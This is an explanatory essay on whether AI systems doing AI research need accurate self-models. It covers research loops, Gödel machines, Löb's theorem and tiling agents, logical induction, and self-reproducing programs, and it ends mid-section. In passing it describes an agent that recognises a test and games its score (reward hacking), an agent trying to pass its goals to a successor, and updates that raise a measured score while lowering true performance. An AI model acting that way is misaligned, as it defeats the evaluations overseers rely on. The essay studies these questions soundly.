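# Does automating AI research require a system to model itself accurately?

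## What the question asks

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop AI systems, including their own successors. AI agents, which are language models with tools for acting on a computer, now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments for the companies that built them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models write most of the company's code. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to *Technical primer*, an introduction that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026. The primer also describes a possible feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which then produces more capable AI.

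An old and intuitive view holds that a machine must understand itself before it can improve itself. On this view, self-improvement depends on a self-model, meaning any information a system holds about itself and uses to predict or change its own behaviour. The rival view is that a supply of candidate changes and a sound test of each one are enough. Comparing the two views first requires specifying what the machine does when it "improves itself" and what it would be modelling.

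### One round of research

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes AutoResearch, a very simple case built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent starts with a training script, a program that feeds data to a neural network and adjusts the numbers, called weights, that determine how the network behaves. The agent edits the script and runs it for a short fixed time, such as five minutes on one graphics processor. It then reads the validation loss, a measure of the network's error on data held back from training. The agent keeps the edit if the loss fell and undoes it otherwise, then tries another edit. It can repeat this indefinitely.

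*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) breaks the cycle into finer steps. The agent picks one hypothesis, edits the code to match, and checks that the new version stays within limits on size and computation. Before the run, it logs the motivation, the relevant literature, the exact change and the budget. After the run, it extracts the score and compares it with the current champion's, and the new version becomes the champion if its score is better. The designers allowed only one experiment at a time because parallel runs would make it harder to tell which change caused which result. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), by contrast, many candidates branch from the same best model and run side by side, and that model stays in place until every trial in the round has finished.

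The research loop is the cycle of proposing a change, implementing it, testing it, keeping or dropping it, and starting again. Let A be the agent, S the system it changes, and E the evaluator that scores the result. In each round, A proposes a changed system S′. The loop keeps S′ if E(S′) is better than E(S), a rule that does not include A.

### What makes the loop recursive

In Karpathy's example, the agent improves a small network without changing itself, so the hundredth round starts with the same agent as the first. Anthropic runs a similar exercise on each new Claude model, giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still passes a set of correctness checks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster on average, but this did not change Claude itself.

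For the loop to be recursive, S has to lead back to A. The script might train the network that will serve as the next agent, or faster training code might let a laboratory run more experiments on its next agent. People disagree about how much feedback counts as recursive self-improvement. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems, found agreement only that it involves feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some people count any such feedback. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, or for growth that needs no people. METR stopped using the term for technical purposes and instead asks how strong the feedback is and whether it could sustain an acceleration. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, records two versions from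 Anthropic's Jack Clark: a "maximalist" one, in which an AI system designs its successor autonomously, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories compounds.

A definition broad enough to cover all of these is a research loop whose results make its next rounds more productive. It doesn't specify how strong the effect must be or how long it must last. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, uses a stricter definition, which requires a system to keep improving its ability to improve. A program that rewrites other programs to run faster doesn't meet this requirement in his example, even when it is applied to its own source code. The first pass might yield a 20% gain and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain.

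The definition of automation affects whether a system needs self-knowledge. If people direct the work and AI systems carry it out, the people can hold whatever knowledge of the systems' weaknesses the work requires. The fully autonomous definition removes those people, so the knowledge has to come from the AI or from tests, unless the research can proceed without it.

### Whose self?

A laboratory's research loop usually produces a successor, a changed or newly trained system that replaces the old one, though "self-improvement" suggests a single program modifying itself. Yampolskiy noted early on that if most of the source code changes from one generation to the next, it is unclear what "self" refers to, and it may be more accurate to say that the system is building a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. Salvaggio (2026) raises the same question about current forecasts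 in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes two kinds. In the "easy" kind, AI systems replace human researchers and train other, better AI systems from scratch, as if GPT-5 trained GPT-6. In the "hard" kind, a system changes its own architecture while keeping exactly the same memories and goals. The post's claim that the hard kind carries no danger of misalignment depends on its stipulation that the goals survive, and whether they would is a separate empirical question. The easy kind directly extends what laboratories already do, and nothing in its description requires the older system to understand its own workings.

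In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses humans in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. This argument depends on skill at design, and the expectation of self-understanding came from elsewhere. Good did think that people would need to understand the human brain or human thought better to build the first such machine, but this is different from a machine understanding itself.

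The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky foresaw a machine improving "both itself and its model of itself" in a passage that Yampolskiy dates to 1966. Self-modelling became part of a definition with "seed AI", a term that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky claims to have invented. In the mailing-list message *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that a seed AI "understands its own source code" and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture, then use the intelligence it has gained to do so again. He held that this requires self-awareness, meaning reflexive self-modelling rather than conscious experience. According to Cunningham's survey, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro defined self-improving AI in 2007 as a system that "understands its own behavior". The survey's later definitions, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's in 2014, mostly describe designing an improved version or a successor, without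 mentioning self-understanding.

So a seed AI needs self-knowledge by definition, which is no evidence about whether other research loops need it. The 1999 picture also suits hand-written programs, where people can understand the behaviour by reading the source code. The code that runs a language model is short compared with its weights, and most of what the model does depends on the weights.

### Five things "modelling itself" can mean

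A system can have one kind of self-knowledge without the others, and the agent with the training script could use each kind for a different purpose.

A self-description is a readable copy of the system's own code or weights. An agent with a copy of its scaffold (the code, prompts and tools around the language model that make it act as an agent) could run the usual cycle on it, rewording a prompt or adding a tool and comparing scores. With a copy of its weights, it could start the next network from them instead of from random numbers. The agent doesn't need to understand what it copies. For example, it can duplicate or retrain a large model's billions of weights without being able to interpret any of them.

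Capability self-knowledge is knowing what one can and cannot do, and how likely one's answers are to be right. If the agent knows that it writes faulty low-level graphics code, it can try other edits first. If it knows that its hunches about learning rates usually fail, it can test them in short runs before relying on one in a long run. The agent can learn this from records of its past work, without introspection. The log in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research* lists the reasons for each hypothesis next to the result, so the agent or anyone else could count how often its expectations came true.

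Introspective access, a stricter notion, is information about one's own internal states that does not come from watching one's own outputs. The agent might detect that it is reproducing a remembered recipe, even though it wrote that it had reasoned its way to the edit, and so discount its written explanation. How much this adds depends on whether the agent also has privileged access, meaning that it knows the fact more reliably or with less effort than an equally able outsider could. If a second agent could find out as much by reading the transcript or examining the weights, the loop could get the information from that agent instead.

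An agent with situational awareness knows that it is an AI model, and whether someone is training, testing or using it. It could tell a five-minute trial from a run that will produce a released model, and plan for the end of its own session. Designers can sometimes make such knowledge unnecessary. For example, the agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research* has instructions to end its turn as soon as it submits a job, and a separate mechanism hands control back later. Situational awareness can also make reward hacking easier, because an agent that recognises a test and sees how the scoring works can more easily raise the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

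Goal stability means that what a system pursues persists through changes to the system or from the system to its successor. This is a property of the system rather than something it knows, but the system needs a self-model when it tries to preserve its goals. When the script trains a small throwaway network, there are no goals to carry over. When it trains the agent's successor, an agent that wanted to pass on its goals would have to know what they are and find out whether the successor shares them. The validation loss would not settle that, since a successor with different goals might score just as well.

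### Knowing oneself and knowing the system being changed

Most of what the agent needs to know in these examples is about S. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle*, the system under improvement is an existing model with a working training and evaluation pipeline. Engineers supply a plan that names the data, the main metric and the time budget, and they can list changes to avoid because the resulting model would cause problems in deployment. If they suggest no direction, the agent studies the model's code, training configuration and earlier experiments. An agent could model this system very well without holding any beliefs about itself. Yampolskiy notes that Yudkowsky calls such an arrangement, in which one component optimizes another, non-recursive optimization.

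The two kinds of model are more alike when S is the agent's successor. If the successor has a similar design and similar training data, what the agent knows about itself is evidence about the successor. But that evidence is indirect, and the agent could also run the successor and observe it. Even an agent that edits its own scaffold may read the files as any programmer would. So an experiment in which an agent improves its own code is not enough alone to show that self-knowledge caused the improvement. To show that, one would want to compare the agent with an equally able agent editing the same code as an outsider.

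### How strong is "require"?

The claim that self-improvement requires self-knowledge might mean that, even in principle, no research loop without self-knowledge could keep improving, however much time and computing power it had. A single counterexample would refute this, and exhaustive search looks like one. Yampolskiy describes a method that considers every possible string of source code up to some length and selects one that provably improves on the current program. It is certain to find a better program if one exists, but it requires an impractical amount of computation. This method still needs some self-knowledge, because proving that the new program is better requires a formal description of the current one. (The Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after such a proof, is similar.) Replacing the proof with a trial run would remove the need for a description, but the method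 would lose its guarantee.

Self-knowledge is necessary in practice if loops without it would stall or exhaust their budget before getting very far. A weaker claim is that self-knowledge only speeds up the work, so a loop without it reaches the same place later. Which claim is true can depend on how much time and compute each test takes. Suppose one edit in twenty lowers the loss. Blind search, which generates changes without predicting their effects and keeps those that score well, then needs an average of twenty runs per success, or 100 minutes at five minutes a run. An agent that could rule out half the bad edits beforehand, and never a good one, would need 10.5 runs, or about 53 minutes. That saving is convenient, but if each run took a month on a large cluster, the same proportional saving might decide whether the project went ahead.

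The forecasts in this example are about the training script, so they belong to the agent's model of S. The agent's self-knowledge here is its estimate of how far to trust those forecasts. If they were no better than chance, the agent would discard good edits at the same rate as bad ones and save no runs.

Five kinds of self-knowledge and three strengths of claim give fifteen possible positions, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others. If an agent improves by reading its own code, for example, that is not evidence that introspective access is necessary.

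### The external evaluator

The alternative to self-knowledge is an external evaluator (E in the rule above), a test of proposed changes that the system proposing them does not control. Even if A were wrong about itself in every respect, the loop would still keep the changes that score better and drop the rest. A's self-knowledge can affect which changes it proposes and in what order, and so how fast S improves, but not which of the proposed changes are kept.

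*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) applied this arrangement to three tasks: lowering a language model's loss under a size limit, pretraining a small language model on a fixed budget, and speeding up the training of an image classifier while keeping its accuracy above a set level. The evaluator was responsible for the measurements, and nobody intervened during the search. The same loop improved all three starting recipes. Language models brought a great deal of learned knowledge about training neural networks to the search. The loop was not recursive, because the recipes were for other models. The result shows that knowledge of the task and an outside test can be enough to improve a training recipe.

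It is less clear how far this extends. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes the success of Karpathy's loop to its signal being a single unambiguous number, and much of research has no such number. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers, and Salvaggio quotes its description of every improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". Salvaggio also reports a study in which agents tackled the research questions of unpublished conference papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents did not change course when an approach had plainly failed. Either poor research judgement or poor knowledge of their own errors would explain this.

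The test also has to stay hard enough to rank candidates, and a fixed test can no longer do that once every candidate passes. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* reserves the term in its title for loops in which later rounds face a harder test that the agent still does not control, though it observes that current systems work best while the evaluator stays fixed. Whoever writes the next test has to know what the current system can and cannot do. If a person or a separate AI writes it, the loop still runs without self-knowledge. If the system has to write the test for its own successor, it needs some capability self-knowledge or a way of measuring itself from outside.

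## Theory: programs that rewrite themselves only after a proof

The research loops described so far judge a changed system by running it and reading a score. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber replaced the score with a mathematical proof. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite serves its goal better than carrying on unchanged. Schmidhuber preferred proof because some changes take too long to test. If the goal is to do well over a whole lifetime, fully testing one new strategy takes that entire lifetime, leaving no time to test another.

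The machine stores its knowledge of itself as explicit axioms, so we can distinguish the parts that are easy to supply from those that are not.

### How a Gödel machine works

The machine runs on a computer whose whole memory at step t is a string of bits, s(t). Part of that string is the machine's program, p, which has two components that run side by side. One is a problem solver, which deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher. The machine's goal is a utility function, u, such as the reward it can expect from now until the end of its lifetime T:

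u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here Env is the state of the environment and r(t) is the reward at step t.

The proof searcher starts with six kinds of axiom:

- Hardware axioms specify how the memory changes from one step to the next. One might state that the pointer to the current instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each computation and the value of each input that counts as reward or punishment.
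- Environment axioms state whatever is known about how the world responds to the machine's outputs. This can be as little as a set of probability distributions that includes the true one.
- Initial-state axioms list the contents of memory at step 1, and therefore the whole program p, with the proof searcher included.
- Utility axioms define u.
- The remaining axioms supply ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings.

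The searcher runs short proof-writing programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, because listing all possible proofs from the shortest upwards would take time exponential in the length of the proof. Each technique w has a prior probability P(w). In phase i, the searcher runs every technique whose prior probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for up to 2ⁱ·P(w) steps. A technique with probability 1/8 therefore gets up to one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and 128 in phase 10. A technique can lengthen its proof only by adding an axiom, the result of an inference rule or an observed fact about the memory, so the proof cannot contain an invalid step.

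A technique can also write a candidate program called *switchprog*, which may alter p in any way. The machine runs *switchprog* if the searcher proves a "target theorem" of this form:

u(state at t₁ with the switch on) > u(state at t₁ with the switch off)

The switch is a single bit. If it is on, control passes to *switchprog*; otherwise, p keeps running and looking for other rewrites. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the theorem and making the switch both take time.

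Schmidhuber argues that the machine need not wait for a better rewrite once it finds one that passes, because the inequality already accounts for that option. The right-hand side is the value of leaving the switch off, which covers everything p might do afterwards, including finding and making better rewrites. If waiting were worth more, the target theorem would be false, and a reliable proof system could not prove it. The left-hand side likewise includes every later rewrite that *switchprog* would lead to. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms, the utility function and the proof searcher that the machine started with.

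Strictly, this argument needs the axioms to be sound, so that what they prove about utility is true. It assumes only that they are consistent, meaning that they never prove a contradiction, and a consistent system can still prove falsehoods.

### The cheap part and the expensive part

The machine needs an exact description of itself. This is easy to supply, because Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can include a routine that prints the whole program. The one complication Schmidhuber discusses is that some parts of memory, such as the pointers that the reading routine uses, change while the machine reads them. The machine does not read those parts directly, but it can sometimes work out their values from its code.

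The target theorem is much harder, because it compares two entire futures. Schmidhuber points out that the machine need not calculate the utility of either, only show which is higher. His example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines, which he expects to be easy to justify because the switch takes so little time. But a faster proof searcher helps only if the rewrites it leads to are good, which requires that what it proves is true. Schmidhuber's optimality argument assumes this from outside the machine, but in general the machine itself would have to prove it about its own axioms.

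The machine must also pass over any improvement whose value it cannot prove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no automatic gate that always accepts or rejects can judge every program correctly. The proof uses a candidate program that runs the gate on its own code, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. A Gödel machine with a deadline for each decision is such a gate, so if it never accepts a bad rewrite, it must miss some good ones. Letting the gate make random choices does not help, even if it may err a third of the time.

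Missing some improvements is tolerable. A program's difficulty in trusting its own proofs is more serious, because it can rule out successors that are plainly safe.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that can express arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. "T ⊢ φ" means that T has a proof of the sentence φ. Since numbers can encode proofs, T can itself express the claim that such a proof exists, which logicians write as □φ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955:

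If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

If T can prove □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true"), then T can already prove φ. T therefore cannot prove that its proofs are reliable for sentences it cannot already prove. If φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ means that T is consistent, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

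*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies the proof's ingredients as three rules about □ and self-referential sentences. The first rule is that if T proves something, T also proves that it is provable. The second is that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion. The third is that T can prove the first rule, in the form □α → □□α. The proof starts with a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ".

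1. If ψ is provable, then so is "if ψ is provable, then φ", and so is the statement that ψ is provable. Hence φ is provable. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption, T ⊢ □φ → φ. Combining the two gives T ⊢ □ψ → φ.
3. That is exactly what ψ states, so T ⊢ ψ.
4. T therefore also proves □ψ, and with step 2 it proves φ.

These steps also apply outside arithmetic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent in the same way once they allow self-referential sentences. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

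### A parent that must reject a safe successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-improvement in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A design "tiles" if an agent with that design would approve a successor with the same design, so that the design can repeat like tiles on a floor.

Suppose that a parent and its child both reason in T, and both take an action only after proving that it achieves a goal G. The parent is deciding whether to build the child. It does not know what the child will do, but it knows the child's rule. For any action b:

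child does b → □(b → G)

To approve the child, the parent has to prove that if the child does b, then G. The missing step is □(b → G) → (b → G), which says that if T proves b is safe, then b is safe. "Trusting" T here means being able to prove such statements. By Löb's theorem, T proves this one only if it already proves b → G, in which case the parent could have approved b without trusting T. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes more generally that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it already proves that statement. If T could prove such an implication for every sentence, including contradictions, it would prove a contradiction.

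Suppose the parent protects a backup, and G is the statement "the backup survives". If the child's only task is to delete a temporary folder, the parent can check that the backup is not in that folder, prove G, and approve the child.

Now suppose instead that the child handles requests from people. It carries out a request if and only if it finds a proof in T that doing so leaves the backup intact, and it searches for as long as that takes. One request is to erase the backup. Let e be the sentence "the child erases the backup". Since e rules out G, a proof of e → G amounts to a proof that e never happens. So the child's program gives:

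e ↔ □¬e

The child erases the backup exactly when T proves that the child does not erase it. If T did prove this, the child would eventually find the proof and erase the backup. T would then also prove that the erasure happens, because every step of a program that stops can be proved in T, and so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, then, there is no such proof, and the child does not erase the backup in response to this request. But the parent needs that proof to approve the child, so it has to reject a child that would never have done any harm and that follows the parent's own rule.

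The obstacle in this example is that the proof the parent needs does not exist. The parent already has the child's complete source code and understands it perfectly, so it does not lack self-description. Schmidhuber had to answer the objection that automated theorem proving was too hard. That objection is much weaker now that, as Levine notes, AI systems take part in mathematical discovery and often produce machine-checkable proofs, but a more capable prover would not help here.

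Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the effect either. For any fixed length k and sentence φ, T can prove, by checking every candidate, that φ is true if it has a proof of length at most k. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with k, and the parent would have to do the child's searching in advance. One general argument covering every k would be better. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a bounded version of Löb's theorem, following the mathematician Andrew Critch, that applies to such arguments. If T proves that, for all k beyond some point, φ[k] is true whenever it has a proof of length at most k, then φ[k] has such a proof for all large enough k. How large k has to be in a standard system is one of Levine's open problems.

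### Trusting a successor whose actions one cannot predict

A parent cannot settle whether to trust a more capable child by working out everything the child would ever do. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, announces a paper on this problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Their "Vingean principle", named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is that an agent must reason about smarter successors abstractly, because an agent that could predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about one's own future versions.

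The LessWrong article *Vingean reflection* notes that the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, could not foresee its moves. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which justified the belief that whatever it played would be aimed at winning. In the formal theory, the parent's reasoning may therefore refer to the child's actions only in general statements, such as "for every action b that the child takes", and never by listing them.

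This requirement rules out some standard models of a rational agent. An agent that uses backward induction, for example, finds its best final move first and works back to the present, so it has a plan for every contingency before it acts. *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on open problems in the field, contrasts this with an agent that can choose now without having settled all its later choices, as any agent with limited computing power must.

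For recursive self-improvement, this requires a fairly specific self-model. The parent must know the purpose of its successor's decision procedure and why the procedure is reliable, without knowing the individual decisions it will make. When the successor shares the parent's design, these are facts about the parent too. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs, but used proofs because they saw no better formal model of abstract reasoning at the time.

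### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to give the child a weaker proof system than the parent's. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus, for each sentence φ, the axiom that if T₀ proves φ, then φ is true. Let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. In the backup example, a parent using T₁ can prove that T₀ is consistent, and therefore that a child using T₀ will never carry out the request to erase.

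The drawback is that every generation uses up a level. A parent at T₃ can approve a child at T₂, which can approve one at T₁, which can approve one at T₀. The system at T₀ cannot approve an equal. Starting with a very strong system only delays this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. So a parent with all of ZFC has many systems it can give its child, but all of them are weaker than its own. It is unclear how much this would matter in practice, since little engineering depends on strong axioms. The loss might have no effect over a handful of rewrites, but a loop meant to run indefinitely would exhaust any finite supply of levels.

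Another option is to prove less about each change. A compiler might prove that a rewritten program gives the same outputs as the old one, without proving anything about the rest of the program's lifetime. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, the computer scientist Nada Amin proposes a version of this, in which programs able to modify themselves attach a proof to every modification. Progress in verification and language models has made this more realistic. Such proofs can guarantee particular properties of a system that keeps changing. If the proof checker stays fixed, it works as an external evaluator, and the trust in its logic comes from the people who installed it. The Löbian obstacle returns if the system may replace the checker and has to justify the replacement itself.

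Other researchers gave up certainty and worked with probabilities instead. Löb's theorem concerns systems that either prove a sentence or do not, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that it doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The forum post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents a scheme by Paul Christiano in which a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The system can know these probabilities as precisely as one likes but never exactly, which avoids the paradoxes. A computer could not feasibly run the scheme.

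In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues developed a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. The method, called a logical inductor, revises the probabilities day by day while a slow process produces proofs. The probabilities behave like prices in a market. By definition, no trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profit by betting at those prices.

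Logical inductors satisfy a form of self-trust. An inductor gives φ a probability of at least 95% conditional on later thinking φ more than 95% likely, even if it currently thinks φ unlikely. It also does not expect its future beliefs to be wrong, on balance, in any particular direction. This gives the inductor a general reason to rely on conclusions it has not yet reached, which is roughly what the parent could not get from T.

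This self-trust can only be approximate. Consider a sentence that says "on a certain future day, the inductor will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the future probability turns out to be exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so an inductor that deferred to that exact value would be making a mistake. Logical inductors avoid this by assigning the sentence a very low probability if they suppose its future probability is exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 if they suppose only that it is extremely close to 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) therefore states the self-trust property with only limited-precision access to future beliefs.

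These results have two limitations. They describe what happens in the long run, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. They are also about beliefs, whereas a parent needs to trust its child's decisions. Demski and Martín Soto had tried to build a decision theory on logical induction, but the result was unsatisfactory and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

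*Understanding Trust* directly studies the decisions of agents that maximise expected utility. It defines one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action they would have wanted to commit to before seeing their present observation. Under a list of assumptions, Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. The agent must know that its later actions will come from the same decision rule, but it need not know what those actions will be, so the result is consistent with the Vingean principle.

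The theorem's assumptions are strong. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and cannot trigger further self-modifications. The agent must also value its own future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. Their theorem is also about an agent that has no incentive to change itself, which is only part of what self-improvement needs, since an agent that tiles perfectly might never get better.

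### Agents that do not demand proof

These limits apply only to agents that require a proof before they change themselves. An agent that edits a training script and keeps whatever lowers the loss never proves anything, so Löb's theorem cannot stop it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that working systems have replaced Schmidhuber's guarantees with statistical estimates and benchmark scores. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, named after Schmidhuber's design, chooses between versions of its code by testing them.

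The objection succeeds as an argument against necessity. The Löbian obstacle shows that a particular standard of acceptance is too strict for agents that apply it to their equals. It gives no reason to think that a loop with a weaker standard would stall. With a weaker standard, the system loses the guarantee about the future but still needs some reason to trust a successor. A test gives evidence about what the successor did during the test, but the successor may later face new situations and choose successors of its own.

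Moser and colleagues show that if every trial has a time limit and the list of candidates is finite, a program can simulate every candidate and find one that improves the time-limited score, if the list contains one. But they also construct a series of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers the true one. Longer experience does not fully solve the problem. Demski and colleagues observe that an agent cannot learn from observation how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never sees all the consequences in a finite time.

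A reason to trust a successor might be an argument that the score tracks the goal, or evidence that the successor's decision procedure resembles one with a good record. An agent working alone would need to know something about its own reliability to use either, but in a laboratory other people or systems can supply that knowledge. An engineer who believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, for instance, can approve the child in the backup example, although its parent never could.

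## Theory: a proposed threshold of self-knowledge

An agent that tests its changes instead of proving their value escapes the Löbian obstacle, but it might still need to know itself in some other way. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues conjectured that a system can keep improving itself without people only if it can recover its own code, simulate that code and change it in response. They call this capacity introspection, although it is closer to simulating a self-description than to introspective access.

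The idea of a threshold comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked in the late 1940s on machines that build other machines.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed, von Neumann proposes that machines above a critical size can build others as complex as themselves or more so, while smaller machines can build only simpler ones. This reconciles two observations that seem to conflict. Living things have, over time, had descendants far more complex than themselves. But a machine tool is more complex than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it plus instructions for building it. Von Neumann guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts, but he had no proper measure of what he called "complication".

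His self-reproducing machine floats among a supply of spare parts and has four components:

- The constructor, A, reads a description L(X) of any machine X and builds X.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description.
- The controller, C, sets A and B to work in turn, attaches the copied description to the new machine and releases it.
- The description L(A+B+C) covers the other three components.

With this description, the machine builds another A+B+C and gives it a copy of the description, so the offspring can do the same. *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1948) explains why this is not circular. A designer can finish A, B and C before writing the description and attaching it. The description does not have to describe itself, because B copies it.

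The machine therefore uses its description in two ways. A interprets it as instructions. B copies it like a punched tape, without interpreting it, so the machine can pass on its whole design without understanding any of it.

Von Neumann's self-copying machine, which inspired the threshold, works from a stored description of itself. He considered having the machine examine itself instead, but rejected the idea because it would have to stimulate each working part and observe the response, which might change that part or others before the copying was finished. A stored description would not change in this way. He also suspected that direct self-examination would lead to logical paradoxes.

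Suppose the machine also contains an extra device, D, and its description includes D. A random change to the part of the description that covers A, B or C will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. A change to the part that covers D gives the offspring a modified device, D′, and the offspring can still reproduce and pass D′ on. Most random changes prevent reproduction, but some produce new functions that later generations inherit, and nothing in the machine has to predict or judge them. Von Neumann did not prove that such machines would become more efficient, because he thought "efficiency" needed a clearer definition first.

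### Programs that contain their own text

The software counterpart of this machine is a quine, a program that prints its own source code. This line of Python is an example:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The text in quotation marks is a template for the whole line, with %r marking the gap where the template itself goes. The last command fills that gap with the template and prints the result. (Python turns the doubled percent sign into a single one.) Like von Neumann's machine, the program uses one piece of text both as instructions and as material to copy.

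Kleene's second recursion theorem, which supplied the Gödel machine with its self-description, extends this from printing to any computation. Let f be a procedure that takes the text of any program and always returns the text of some program. The theorem guarantees that there is a program e such that

e ≃ f(e)

where ≃ means that the two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs. The proof is short. For any program u, let d(u) be the program that runs u on u's own text, treats the output as a new program and runs that. Let v be a program that computes f(d(x)) from x, and let e be d(v). Running e means first running v on its own text, which gives f(d(v)), or f(e), and then running f(e).

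If f turns any text x into a program that prints x, then e is a quine. More generally, the theorem lets a programmer include "take my own source code" as a step in any program.

### A program that simulates, scores and rewrites itself

Zhang and colleagues build their self-improving program from three procedures, each of which always finishes:

- f_T simulates a program x for at most T steps and records what happens.
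- V, the evaluation function, scores the record.
- M, the modification function, uses the score and the text of x to write a changed program.

Together they form a procedure g(x) = M(V(f_T(x))), with the text of x passed along at each stage. Some programs never stop, so without the limit T the simulation might never finish and Kleene's theorem would not apply.

Applying the theorem to g gives a program ω with ω ≃ g(ω). Zhang and colleagues describe ω as a program that simulates itself, scores the result and writes an improved successor. But the equation, taken literally, means that ω and its rewritten version compute the same thing, so the rewrite could make the program faster but could not change its answers. A simple fix is to apply Kleene's theorem instead to h, where h(x) is a program that prints g(x). This gives a program that prints its own rewritten version. Running that version produces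 the next one, and so on through a sequence S₀, S₁, S₂.

For example, a program that sorts lists might record that it compares the same two items many times. V would give this a low score, and M would write a successor that stores the result of each comparison. M and V can also involve much less insight, since Zhang and colleagues allow them to stand for a genetic algorithm or reinforcement learning. If they search for proofs, the program becomes equivalent to a Gödel machine.

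### What the two theorems establish

The completeness theorem states that a program consisting of a body H and a description of H can turn into any source code in a finite number of rewrites, with every program before the last still able to recover and rewrite its own text. The program can also replace the part that does the rewriting by storing the new part as data, handing control to it and then overwriting the old one.

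In the proof, V accepts everything, and M writes out all possible strings, shortest first, until the program contains the target text, which a final rewrite installs. This search uses no foresight and could take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rewrites for a 1,000-bit target. The proof also chooses M to suit the target. Under the paper's definition of a rewrite, a program's stored V and M determine its successor, so a program whose M returns the text unchanged will never become anything else. The proof therefore supports the weaker claim that for any given target, whether or not it is an improvement, some choice of V and M leads to it.

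The necessity theorem goes in the other direction. It applies to a finite system that meets two conditions:

- Self-containment: nothing outside the system supplies any of its source code.
- Complete directed self-modification: for any region of its code and any new content, the system itself can work out and make that edit, leave the rest unchanged and still have the same ability afterwards.

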